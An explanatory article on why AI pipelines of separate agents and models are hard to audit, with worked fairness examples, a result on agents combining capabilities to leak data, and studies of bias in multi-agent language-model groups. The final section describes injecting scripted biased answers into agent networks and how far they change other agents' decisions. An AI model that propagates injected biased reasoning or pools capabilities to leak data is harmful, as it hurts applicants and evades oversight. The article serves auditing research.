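# Compositional opacity: why AI pipelines built from separate agents are hard to audit

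## What is a multi-agent pipeline, and what does it mean to audit one?

Compositional opacity occurs when an auditor can examine each part of an AI system but cannot combine the parts' states and records into an explanation of the whole. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that AI systems rarely consist of a single model. Instead, several models are part of a longer chain that includes data collection, software and later decisions. A person who applies for a loan or a job sees only the result of the whole chain.

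### Agents, contexts and pipelines

An agent is a program in which an AI model plans, acts through tools and reads the results in a loop. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, and feeds the results back to it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

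A model's context is the text and data it can read when it produces its next output, including its instructions, any documents, and the earlier steps of its own work. An agent's state includes its model's context and anything else the agent holds at a given moment that affects what it does next, such as saved memory and unfinished tool calls. The agent's state space is the set of all its possible states. Part of the state is the model's internal representation, the numbers that encode what the model has taken from its input.

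A pipeline is any system in which the output of one component is the input of the next. The components can be agents or simpler models. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and assembles their results. Each sub-agent works on its part in its own context. A handoff is the transfer of a task or result between agents. A trace records the inputs, outputs and tool calls of a run in order.

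Elaborate teams of agents were still unusual in business in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few organisations connected agents by design. The exception was software development, where products such as OpenAI's let one agent create others. Short chains with a narrow job were more common, such as one component that sorts a customer's query and a specialist component that answers it.

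### An invented lending pipeline

A hypothetical lender decides on personal loans using four components. A document reader, which is an agent, extracts figures from the files that applicants upload. An income estimator, a small statistical model that the lender trained itself, turns those figures into one monthly income. A credit-risk scorer, which the lender buys from a vendor, estimates the chance that the applicant will default. A deciding agent applies the lender's policy and writes the rejection letter if the loan is denied. The deciding agent also starts each run by assigning the uploaded files to the document reader without opening them, which makes it the orchestrator and the document reader its sub-agent.

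Ana Ruiz, a hospital technician, asks for $12,000. She uploads three monthly payslips, for $2,600, $2,600 and $1,100, and a letter from her employer. The letter explains that the $1,100 payslip is low because Ruiz took unpaid leave to care for her father, and that she has since returned to full pay.

The document reader's output form has fields for amounts but none for explanations, so it passes on only three numbers. The income estimator averages them to $2,100. It also computes a wide margin of error, but the next component accepts only a single figure, so the margin isn't passed on. The scorer combines the $2,100 with Ruiz's credit-bureau file and returns a 17% chance of default. This is above the lender's 15% ceiling, so the deciding agent refuses the loan and gives "insufficient income" as the reason. If the income figure had been $2,600, the scorer would have returned 13% and Ruiz would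 have received the loan.

| Component | What it holds that the others lack | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The employer's letter and the page images | Three monthly amounts |
| Income estimator | The margin of error around its estimate | $2,100 |
| Credit-risk scorer | The credit-bureau file, and the formula that links income to risk | 17% |
| Deciding agent | The lender's policy, the 15% ceiling and the grounds for the letter's wording | The refusal letter |

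The reader copied the amounts correctly, the average is right, and the deciding agent followed its policy. Although the stated reason fairly describes the number that the deciding agent received, it describes Ruiz poorly.

### Separate contexts, separate representations, separate owners

Components can be closed to one another in three ways, and the differences matter because each calls for a different remedy.

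Contexts are separate when one component never reads what another has read. The deciding agent never saw the employer's letter. Reid and colleagues call the general condition "distributed multi-agent state", meaning that reasoning and decisions are spread across several contexts and no single record contains them all. The lender could greatly reduce this problem by passing more information along or keeping all of it in one log. In many of the narrow chains that Reid and colleagues describe, the delegating component passes on the original context in full, so little can be lost this way.

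Representations are separate when the internal numbers of two models mean different things. Suppose the lender saved every number that the document reader's model and the scorer computed while they handled Ruiz's application. The fortieth number in one list would have no fixed relation to the fortieth in the other, because each model's numbers got their meaning from that model's training. Researchers who work with model internals plan around this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained a separate detector for each of four language models to spot lies from the model's internals. A milder version of the problem affects ordinary data fields. "Monthly income" might mean pay before tax at the lender and pay after tax at the vendor, a mismatch that Reid and colleagues call "semantic divergence". Two firms can settle that with a shared list of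 definitions, but they can't do the same for internal numbers, which have no labels.

Separate ownership means that one party can refuse another access to its component. For example, the vendor may decline to show the lender how its scorer works. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity" and add that each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary and do not combine by default. The obstacle here is permission, so a contract or a legal order can remove it.

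A lender that built all four components itself would have no ownership problem but could still have the other two problems. If a vendor published everything about its scorer, the scorer's internal numbers would still be unrelated to the document reader's. Compositional opacity is therefore a matter of degree. Ruiz's lender has a good deal of it, while a short chain with one owner, full context at every handoff and a complete trace has little.

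### What an auditor wants to know

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. An auditor examining Ruiz's refusal would need to determine whether the outcome was acceptable, why it happened, which component caused it and who is accountable for it.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The lender might conclude that the refusal was wrong and still not know whether to blame the reader's form, the estimator's averaging or the scorer's heavy reliance on income. Failure attribution means identifying which component caused a system to fail, and at which step. Even when attribution succeeds, it can leave nobody accountable. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which investigators have found the agent at fault but cannot connect it to a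 responsible person, for instance because several people shared the account it ran on.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for agent systems and adds the question of whether an auditor can trust that nobody has altered the record. It also distinguishes three easily confused terms. Auditing is the process of reconstructing and checking behaviour. Auditability means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for that process. Accountability is the goal of determining whether the system complied with policy and assigning responsibility if it did not.

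Their framework allows for the verdict that compliance is undecidable. If a rule depends on information that the record has no field for, an auditor cannot tell from the record whether the system followed the rule, however many other events it contains. Suppose Ruiz's lender has promised not to count documented care leave against applicants, but the data that reach the deciding agent have no field for leave. An auditor who has only those data cannot tell whether the lender kept its promise to Ruiz or to anyone else.

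### Parts, wholes and degrees of access

A component audit tests one part of a system on its own. For example, the vendor might run its scorer on past borrowers' files and compare the predictions with what those borrowers repaid. A system-level audit examines how the composed system affects people and things, and why. For the lender, that would mean submitting complete applications, including payslips and letters, and tracing how the system reached its decisions.

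Most current audits do not go this far. Neumann and Singh reviewed audits of systems that use language models and found two main groups. In the first, auditors test models or single components, usually holding everything else fixed, so they miss effects that arise only when components are combined. In the second, auditors test finished applications without examining much of what is inside, so they may notice a failure but be unable to determine how the components produced it.

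What counts as the whole system also depends on who is looking. The scorer is one component of the lender's pipeline, but to the vendor it is a complete product, perhaps with several models inside. The vendor can therefore truthfully report that it audited its whole system, and the lender should still treat that report as a component audit.

The other distinction concerns how much an auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals. White-box access opens the full system, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input). "Outside-the-box" access covers background material such as documentation,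 source code and training data. The paper also notes a drawback of black-box access that matters for pipelines: it hides which subsystems the system contains, so an auditor cannot study them separately.

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, outside researchers and users have black-box access, and regulators and trusted third parties have something in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access to the most advanced models is still at the developer's discretion.

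In a pipeline, though, a single auditor usually has several levels of access at once. Ruiz's lender has full access to its own income estimator. If the document reader runs on a rented language model, the lender has the prompts and logs but not the weights. For the vendor's scorer, it sees only inputs and outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can match logs against prompts but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause, with much lower confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that real access is often patchier, with logs available but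 not the system prompt, or weights but not the training data.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with varying amounts of model access, data and computing power. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor had enough computing power to use them. In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however much data they had, while those with access to the internals did better. Both tasks used small classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, so the figures will not carry over to a lending pipeline, but the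 explanation probably will. A gap between groups is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can measure it. None of the tasks required the auditor to work out why a system reached its decision, which is what Ruiz would ask.

### Two measures of a fair outcome

To judge whether outcomes are acceptable, auditors of hiring and lending often start with the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Suppose the invented lender's records look like this.

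| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Approved | 120 | 45 |
| Applicants who would repay | 125 | 50 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 100 | 40 |

The lender approves 120 of 200 applicants in group A, or 60%, and 45 of 100 in group B, or 45%. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of US employment guidelines. Goyal and colleagues estimate the difference between rates of this kind, which here is 0.15.

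Equal opportunity instead requires equal approval rates among qualified applicants. If "qualified" means would repay, the lender approves 100 of 125 qualified applicants in group A and 40 of 50 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity, even though the same decisions gave it a ratio of 0.75.

Vadlamani and colleagues recall one such disagreement, over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. Both sides were using the same data, so an auditor has to choose a measure before using the data to judge a system.

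Equal opportunity is also hard to measure in lending. A lender can calculate the selection-rate ratio from decisions and group membership alone, but the last two rows of the table depend on who would have repaid, which it never observes for the applicants it rejects. If Ruiz would have repaid her $12,000, rejecting her lowers her group's approval rate among qualified applicants, but the lender can't detect this from its repayment records.

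## Why can every component pass its audit while the whole system fails?

Ana Ruiz lost her loan because the handoffs between components dropped information that mattered. A system can also fail when every component gets all the information it needs and meets its standard, partly because the errors that each standard allows add up across the system.

### Small gaps multiply

Suppose a company screens résumés and then interviews everyone who passes the screen.

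| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass the screen | 800 (40%) | 680 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Get the job after the interview | 400 (50% of 800) | 289 (42.5% of 680) | 0.85 |
| Get the job, out of all applicants | 20% | 14.45% | 0.72 |

If separate audits of a hiring process's screen and interview each find that group B's selection rate is 0.85 of group A's, both stages clear the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The share of a group that gets the job equals the share that passes the screen times the share of those people who then pass the interview. Group B's overall rate is therefore 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of group A's, so the process as a whole falls below the threshold.

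A two-stage process needs a ratio of about 0.895 at each stage to guarantee an overall ratio above 0.8, and a seven-stage process needs 0.969. The gaps compound here because the same group does worse at both stages. If group B had done better than group A in the interview, the gaps would have partly cancelled out.

A real hiring process with seven stages shows a similar pattern. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings. The agency's analysts shortlisted Spanish candidates at a rate of 10.27% and EU candidates at 5.80%, a ratio of 0.565. The agency forwarded the two groups to employers at overall rates of 0.518% and 0.200%, a ratio of 0.386. If everyone forwarded had first been shortlisted, the ratio for the forwarding step alone was about 0.68. Galdón-Clavell treats these gaps as indicative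 only, because 14.5% of records lacked a country of origin and the data did not cover language skills or the recognition of foreign qualifications.

### Separate tests leave the joint result open

Multiplying the ratios works only if the interview audit covers the people who passed the screen. A vendor that tests its product alone often tests it on the full pool of applicants instead, and then the two audits may provide very little information about the combined result.

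Suppose one vendor sells a résumé screen and another sells a skills test. Each vendor tests its product on the same 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and each product passes 60% of both groups. The employer will interview only applicants who pass both. That could be anywhere from 20 to 60 people in each group, and the separate pass rates aren't enough to work out the number.

Let *p* be the share of a group that passes the screen and *q* the share that passes the skills test. The people who pass both are among those who pass the screen and among those who pass the skills test, so their share cannot exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*. For the lower limit, add *p* and *q*. This counts everyone who passes both twice, so subtracting the share who pass both gives the share who pass at least one. That share cannot exceed 1, so the share who pass both must be at least *p* + *q* −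 1. It also can't be negative. Therefore:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ share passing both ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

With *p* = *q* = 0.6, the share can lie anywhere from 20% to 60%. Nothing forces the two groups to the same point in that range:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 60 | 20 |
| Pass only the résumé screen | 0 | 40 |
| Pass only the skills test | 0 | 40 |
| Pass neither | 40 | 0 |

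This could happen if the skilled people in group A also have the usual credentials, while many skilled people in group B do not. Each vendor can truthfully report exact parity, yet the employer interviews group B at a third of group A's rate.

Testing more applicants would not help, because the vendors' reports leave out *which* people passed. An auditor needs both results for each applicant, linked by a common identifier, which can be a code rather than a name. The auditor can then fill in the table above by counting.

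The risk depends on how selective the tests are. If two tests each pass the same share *p* of both groups, the lowest possible ratio between the groups' combined pass rates is (2*p* − 1)/*p*. This ratio is at least 0.8 when *p* is at least five-sixths (about 83.3%), so two such tests cannot together break the four-fifths rule. If each test passes half or fewer of each group, it is possible that nobody in one group passes both. Adding tests widens the range of possible combined pass rates. For example, four tests that each pass 80% of a group could together pass anywhere from 20% to 80% of it.

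In Barcelona, the agency's analysts searched for candidates on TalentClue, a vendor's platform that returned only matching profiles. Galdón-Clavell found that nobody recorded who was excluded, so an auditor could not reconstruct how that stage had treated different groups.

### When two stages judge different qualities

Linking records does not settle what each stage should be fair about. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) defines a pipeline as an ordered series of decision functions with a rule after each one except the last. Each function produces a decision about an applicant, and the rule after it determines whether that decision is good enough for the applicant to continue. If it isn't, the applicant fails and no later function considers them. Later functions can use the applicant's data and some or all of the earlier decisions. In the simplest case, called a filtering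 pipeline, every decision is yes or no and only a yes leads to the next stage.

The fairness measure, (1+ε)-equal opportunity, is a looser form of equal opportunity. A process satisfies it if qualified minority applicants succeed at a rate at least (1+ε) times that of qualified majority applicants. A positive ε represents a deliberate boost to offset a known bias.

Consider only the applicants who would do the job well. For each group, let *i* be the share of them who get an interview and *h* the share of those interviewed who get the job. Nobody gets the job without an interview, so the share who get the job is *i* × *h*. Now suppose that:

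- *i* for the minority is at least (1+ε) times *i* for the majority
- *h* for the minority is at least (1+δ) times *h* for the majority

Multiplying the two inequalities shows that *i* × *h* for the minority is at least (1+ε)(1+δ) times *i* × *h* for the majority, so the fairness factors of the stages multiply. The same algebra applies to shortfalls, with 0.85 in place of each factor.

Bower and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified on average, compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. If the company makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, it can expect to interview 15 majority and five minority applicants and to hire 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority applicants. Applying the same preference only at the hiring stage gives the same expected hires. But if the company applies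 it at the interview stage and then makes minority interviewees one third as likely as majority interviewees to be hired, it can expect to hire 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, exactly in proportion to the applicants. Auditors examining each stage separately would report a strong preference for minority applicants in interviews and for majority applicants in hiring.

The derivation makes a demanding assumption, because the share *i* describes people who would do the *job* well, while whoever runs the résumé screen will probably judge it by how it treats people with good *résumés*. Bower and colleagues give the example of a good worker who has a poor résumé and never had guidance on writing one.

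Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants who would do the job well. Of these, 90 in group A have good résumés, but only 45 in group B do. The screen passes 80% of good résumés from either group and rejects all the others, so 72 good workers from group A and 36 from group B get interviews. The interviewer then hires half of the good workers interviewed from each group, 36 from group A and 18 from group B.

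The screen is fair by its own standard, with 80% of good résumés passing in both groups. The interview is also fair by its own standard, with a rate of 50% for both groups. Yet a good worker from group B is half as likely to get the job as one from group A. Linking the two audits by person would reveal the gap only if the auditor also knew which rejected applicants would have been good workers, and employers rarely learn that.

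An organisation that runs both stages can at least try to judge the screen by the quality it ultimately wants. A vendor that sells only the screen may not know how the people who pass it turn out. Ruiz's lender has a similar mismatch, since its income estimator is judged on whether it is correct on average, while the loan decision is supposed to depend on whether she would repay.

### Treating similar people similarly

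These examples all compare groups, but Dwork and Ilvento's *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) mainly concerns individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of a favourable decision. For a given task, a metric assigns every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1, and their chances may differ by no more than that distance.

If two people are at a distance of 0.4, a check that one passes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5 is individually fair, because the gap between their chances is no larger than the distance. If each person has to pass the check twice, independently, their chances become 0.81 and 0.25, a gap of 0.56. With three checks the gap grows to 0.60. It stays above the permitted 0.4 through eight checks and drops below it at nine, when the first person has only a 39% chance and the second has almost none.

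Dwork and Ilvento contrast this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much published data can reveal about any one person. The privacy loss from separate releases adds up in a well-understood way, so an organisation can track the total against a set limit. Unfairness, however, can rise or fall as components are added, depending on how they combine.

Fairness is even harder to predict when the components perform different tasks. In one example, a university admits ten students with identical academic records. Two can pay the fees without help, five need a quarter of the cost, and three need all of it. The aid office has limited money, so it gives each student the same chance, say 50%, of receiving a full package. Admissions and the aid office each treated the ten students alike, but the two who can pay are certain to be able to attend, while each of the other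 eight has only a 50% chance.

Components can also interfere by competing for the same person. Suppose a jobs advertiser and a household-goods advertiser both bid for one slot on a web page, and the household-goods advertiser always wins when both bid. Two women are equally qualified for the job, and the jobs advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. The household-goods advertiser bids for one of them, a new mother, 70% of the time and for the other 20% of the time. The new mother sees the job advertisement with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, and the other woman with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the jobs advertiser might notice it was reaching too few women and bid more for women in general. That could equalise the figures for men and women while still reaching too few new mothers, and an advertiser with no data on parenthood could not detect the remaining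 gap.

Group averages can hide a further problem. In another of their examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of passing a check, while half of the other group has a 100% chance and half has a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%, but if people have to pass the check twice, 56.25% of the first group gets through, compared with 62.5% of the second.

They conclude that testing components alone cannot safely support a positive or negative verdict on the whole system. A negative verdict can be wrong because a component that looks biased may be offsetting a bias elsewhere, as in the hiring example with 1.8 and 0.2 expected hires. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses this possibility of offsetting bias in systems that fetch documents for a language model to use in its answer. It reduces unfairness in the final output by changing only the reranker, the component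 that reorders the fetched documents. Because the fairness of the components does not establish the fairness of the whole, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues for analysing bias across the entire system, including its people and procedures.

A single figure for the whole system can also miss disparities within it. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.758. Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much of the disparities came from the pool of candidates, the vendor's matching or the analysts' judgement.

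### Fair selection, fair scoring and unequal results

The most extreme counterexample involves components that compare people with one another. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study processes that choose a group of people, called a cohort, and then score its members. For example, a company might hire a team and later promote its best performer.

Suppose a company divides all its candidates into ten teams and hires one team at random. Everyone has the same 10% chance, so the selection is fair. A scoring rule then gives each hired candidate a 1 if they are on team seven and a 0 otherwise. The scoring is also fair within each team, because all its members get the same score. Yet two equally good candidates can have completely different prospects once hired, depending on whether they are on team seven. The company can divide the candidates in any way,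 including one designed to disadvantage a minority.

Ordinary pay policies can produce milder versions of this. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two teams of five, where the average qualification is 0.6 in the first team and 0.4 in the second. Under one policy, each team splits a bonus pool of 100, with more going to its most qualified members. Under the other, everyone on a team gets the same bonus, which depends on the team's average qualification.

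| | Team | Qualification | Share of the pool | Equal team bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 35 | 60 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.7 | 25 | 60 |
| Frank | 2 | 0.8 | 57 | 40 |
| George | 2 | 0.6 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Alice has to share the top bonus with an equally strong teammate. George gets more from the pool than Bob despite being less qualified. With equal team bonuses, Alice and Bob have the advantage instead.

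Because of this effect, a well-meant policy can harm the people it was supposed to help. If a company puts its talented minority recruits on the same team for mutual support, they compete with each other for that team's promotion. If it places them on separate teams so that each one stands out, they do worse under equal team bonuses because their teams are weaker on average. The hiring department can't tell which arrangement is fair without knowing how managers will later award pay.

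Dwork and colleagues call checks on average cohort quality or average scores "naive auditing" and show that both can miss serious unfairness. A company could build teams of similar average quality in which almost every minority member has a slightly stronger majority counterpart. Minority employees would then seldom win promotion, even though the averages would look fine.

Average scores fail in a different way. Suppose Danielle's job offer always comes with a 70% chance of promotion. Charlie, equally qualified, gets an offer with certain promotion 70% of the time and one with no chance of promotion the other 30%. Their average chances are identical, but only Charlie's offer settles whether promotion will follow.

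A dishonest company could exploit these gaps by drawing up a list of acceptable teams in which the most talented member is rarely from the minority. Under fairly mild conditions on the list, it could then calculate how often to pick each team so that similar candidates have similar chances of selection. The selection step would then pass an audit for individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues say that testing the pipeline as a single unit would catch this kind of unfairness, although such testing gives little guidance on how to design any one component. They also construct selection methods that stay fair under a range of later scoring policies.

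### From fairness to safety

A similar argument applies to what a system can do. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes each agent by its capabilities and the rules by which some capabilities produce others. An agent counts as safe if no chain of rules leads from its capabilities to a forbidden result.

The proof needs only two capabilities and a rule that having both produces the forbidden result. An agent with only one capability can't apply the rule, so it is safe. But two such agents, one with each capability, can produce the forbidden result together. For example, a records agent might be able to read customers' bank details but have no outside connection, while a correspondence agent can email anyone but can't open the records. They can leak the details only when combined.

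The theorem is correct, but how widely it applies depends on several assumptions. Spera assumes that agents working together pool all their capabilities and that capabilities never run out or expire. In a real pipeline, the handoff limits what passes between agents. If the records agent can return only "verified" or "not verified", the correspondence agent never gets the bank details and the danger disappears. The model also needs a complete list of the rules, which would be hard to write for agents with open-ended tools. It shows what agents *could* reach but doesn't estimate how often they would reach it.

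Spera acknowledges that the underlying idea is old, and that security researchers have spent decades studying attacks that combine permissions. Spera also claims more broadly that checking components separately gives no formal guarantee for the whole system in general, however carefully the components are designed. Some systems are exceptions. If every rule has a single prerequisite, anything two agents can reach together is something one of them could already reach alone.

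Spera examined 900 recorded or annotated sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities jointly. This figure shows only that joint dependencies are common in ordinary tasks; it does not count safety failures. For one benchmark, an automated rule inferred the dependencies, which Spera checked against human labels on a 10% sample. Results for two more datasets were still pending.

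Another theorem in the paper, that successive capabilities bring diminishing returns, fails on the paper's own three-item example. Adding the second capability to an empty set gains one item, but adding it to a set that already has the first gains two: the capability itself and the forbidden result. This error doesn't affect the main proof. Spera has a provisional patent on the method, which is a reason to test its practical value independently.

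### When component results do add up

Component audits can support a conclusion about the whole system if each audit measures the people who reached that stage. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* that if every stage has exact parity among those people, the final result does too. This again follows from the multiplication rule, because equal factors give equal products.

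Checking this condition would have exposed the problem with the résumé screen and the skills test. Of the 60 people in each group who passed the screen, all of group A but only 20 of group B passed the skills test. The skills-test vendor reported parity because it had tested everyone. To test only the people who reached its stage, it would have needed the list of those who passed the screen, so checking even this simple condition requires the two vendors to share records.

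The same result holds for equal opportunity if every stage uses the same definition of a good candidate. If parity is only approximate, the auditor can multiply the ratios measured at each stage to get the overall ratio.

The cohort problem disappears when each person's score does not depend on who else is in the cohort, as when a credit scorer applies a fixed formula to one file at a time. Dwork and colleagues call this case trivial. The problem can still arise when an agent ranks a batch of résumés against each other.

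Combining fair components is also safer when a person needs only one success, such as approval by any one of several lenders. Dwork and Ilvento show that if a fair set of lenders gives everyone at least a 50% chance of at least one approval, adding another fair lender that gives everyone at least a 50% chance keeps the whole set fair. The two people with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 would have chances of 0.99 and 0.75 with two such lenders, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24.

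In Spera's model, an auditor can test safety directly by listing the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to a forbidden result and checking whether the agents' pooled capabilities contain any of them. The check is quick once the list exists, but making the list requires knowing every rule. The auditor also needs to know the capabilities of every agent, including agents that belong to other companies.

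Requiring parity at every stage can also make the selection worse. In two-stage experiments on three standard datasets, Emelianov and colleagues found that the best selection with parity only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise as the best selection with parity at both stages. Precision here is the share of selected people who were good candidates. However, the selection with parity only at the end sometimes treated the groups very differently at the first stage. An employer that wants its component audits to show whether the whole process is fair may therefore have to accept weaker hires.

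## Do systems of language-model agents behave differently from their parts?

The hiring examples so far assume that each component behaves the same way regardless of the others, so a résumé screen passes the same people whatever the skills test does. This may not hold for language-model agents, because other agents' output becomes part of an agent's context and can change its answers. An agent that was fair or honest in a component audit could then behave differently in a system. Several research groups have tested this by comparing models working alone with models working together.

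### Three models discuss a case

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of language models that discussed people's finances. On the Adult Income dataset, the models predicted from a short profile whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On German Credit, they predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The study used ten models from five companies and tested 12 groups on 488 income profiles and eight groups on 763 credit profiles. Most groups had three different models.

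The groups used two discussion formats. In the "memory" format, agents read everyone's answers and keep suggesting refinements. In "collective refinement", each agent drafts an answer independently, then revises it after reading the other drafts. In both formats, the discussion ends when all the agents agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, the last agent's answer becomes the group's answer.

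The main measure of bias is the accuracy gap, the difference between a system's accuracy for men and for women. Madigan and colleagues highlight three groups from the income task:

| Models | Gaps alone | Memory | Collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
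| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group did worse than all its members, and the second did better than all of its own. The full results cover 37 combinations of group and format across both datasets. The group's accuracy gap was larger than every member's in three combinations, smaller than every member's in 11, and within the members' range in the other 23.

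Whether a group seems fairer than its members also depends on the measure. Madigan and colleagues measured the gap in equal opportunity, counting people who actually earn more than $50,000 as qualified. Discussion shrank this gap by a median of 80% on the income task. In the memory format, the first group in the table had a gap of 0.003, while its members alone had gaps between 0.069 and 0.151, so an auditor using this measure would judge the group a success.

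For most measures, the typical change was a reduction. The median change in the accuracy gap on the income task was −3%, but the 95th percentile was +38% and the 99th was +129%. Madigan and colleagues warn that in extreme cases discussion multiplied bias by up to ten. These changes are proportional, so they can be very large when the starting gap is close to zero. The tenfold figure matches Grok 4, whose gap in precision (the share of its "over $50,000" predictions that were right) was 0.023 alone, against 0.256 for a group it joined. Claude Sonnet 4, in the same group, had a gap of 0.277 alone, so the group was much more biased than Grok 4 but slightly less biased than Claude Sonnet 4. The summary figures for German Credit are unreliable because they give a median change of −80% in the equal-opportunity gap, while the largest reduction in the full results is 58%.

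### Could the differences be chance?

Madigan and colleagues report no confidence intervals, significance tests or repeated runs, so a reader has to estimate the sampling error. Suppose the 488 income profiles describe 325 men and 163 women, and a model is right about 76% of the men and 87% of the women. The standard error of its 0.11 gap is:

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 325 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 163) ≈ 0.035

A 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.18, which covers every accuracy gap in the table.

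That overstates the uncertainty about the *change*, because the groups and the lone models answered the same profiles. Only profiles that one got right and the other got wrong affect the difference between them. If these make up a share *d* of each gender's profiles, the standard error of the change in the gap is roughly √(*d*/325 + *d*/163), which is 0.03 if *d* is 10% and 0.02 if *d* is 5%. The first group's gap exceeded its worst member's by 0.018 in one format and 0.021 in the other, equivalent to about three answers among the 163 women, so the rise could easily be chance.

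The comparison has another weakness. The prompt instructed lone models not to give reasoning, while the debating models had to give reasons, so some of the difference may come from writing reasons rather than reading other models' reasons.

Madigan and colleagues write that the bias "cannot be traced to individual agent components". Their results support the narrower claim that the members' gaps are a poor guide to the group's gap. This can happen even in a majority vote without discussion. Suppose three models each make no mistakes about men and misjudge 10% of women. If they misjudge different women, the majority is always right and the gap disappears, but if they misjudge the same women, the gap stays at 0.10. Tracing the bias would mean checking which agents changed their answers and whose arguments they had read first, and Madigan and colleagues don't report trying this. Their advice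 to test the group as well as its members holds even if every increase they report is noise.

### How far one biased answer travels

A controlled intervention makes tracing easier. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) ran networks of five copies of the same model, first normally and then with some agents' answers replaced by scripted ones. The scripted answer was "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, with a sexist reason attached. The researchers could then count how many later decisions changed. They used 1,000 cases from each of three datasets, on income, reoffending and hospital readmission, and ran every set-up five times.

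How the agents were connected made a large difference. In a chain, each agent sees the case and the previous agent's answer. One scripted answer there changed the equal-opportunity gap by as much as 0.70 for Qwen3-8B, the most susceptible model. When every agent could read every other agent's answer and the majority decided, the largest change was 0.25, with four of the five agents scripted. Decisions in a chain generally changed more when the scripted answer came near the end, where fewer agents remained to correct it. In a star, where a central agent consults four others and then decides, scripting the central agent had far more effect than scripting up to three of the others.

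Many models did not follow the bias. In chains, Gemma-4-26B tended to move away from the scripted answer. Gemma-4-12B became erratic. One scripted answer reversed up to 20% of its final decisions, but the reversals affected both genders or cancelled out, so the equal-opportunity gap barely changed and an auditor measuring only that gap would have missed them. As a check, Chataigner and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B random scripted answers. These made its decisions less stable too, but only the sexist answers pushed them consistently in one direction.

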